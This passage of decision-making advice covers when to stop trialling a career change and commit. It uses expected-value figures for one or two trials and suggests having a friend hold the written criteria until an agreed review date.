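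The plan also needs a condition for going further. Without one, a trial can turn into a permanent half-commitment that nobody chose. Someone with good results may keep adding one more course or project before applying for jobs, but this is rarely worthwhile. One trial with 80% accuracy, for example, is enough to act on, whether the result is good or bad. After a good result, the chance of success is about 73% and committing has an expected value of 5.6. A second trial of the same kind would lower that to 4.5, because running it would take away more value than the new information could add. After a bad result, the chance of success is about 14% and a second trial has an expected value below zero.

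The person should reopen the question only if something important changes, such as a firm job offer, the end of a caring responsibility or a large shift in forecasts, and not because of a bad week or an alarming headline. They could also ask a partner or friend to keep the written criteria and read them back on the agreed date, since someone who has just spent three months on a project is badly placed to judge whether it went well.
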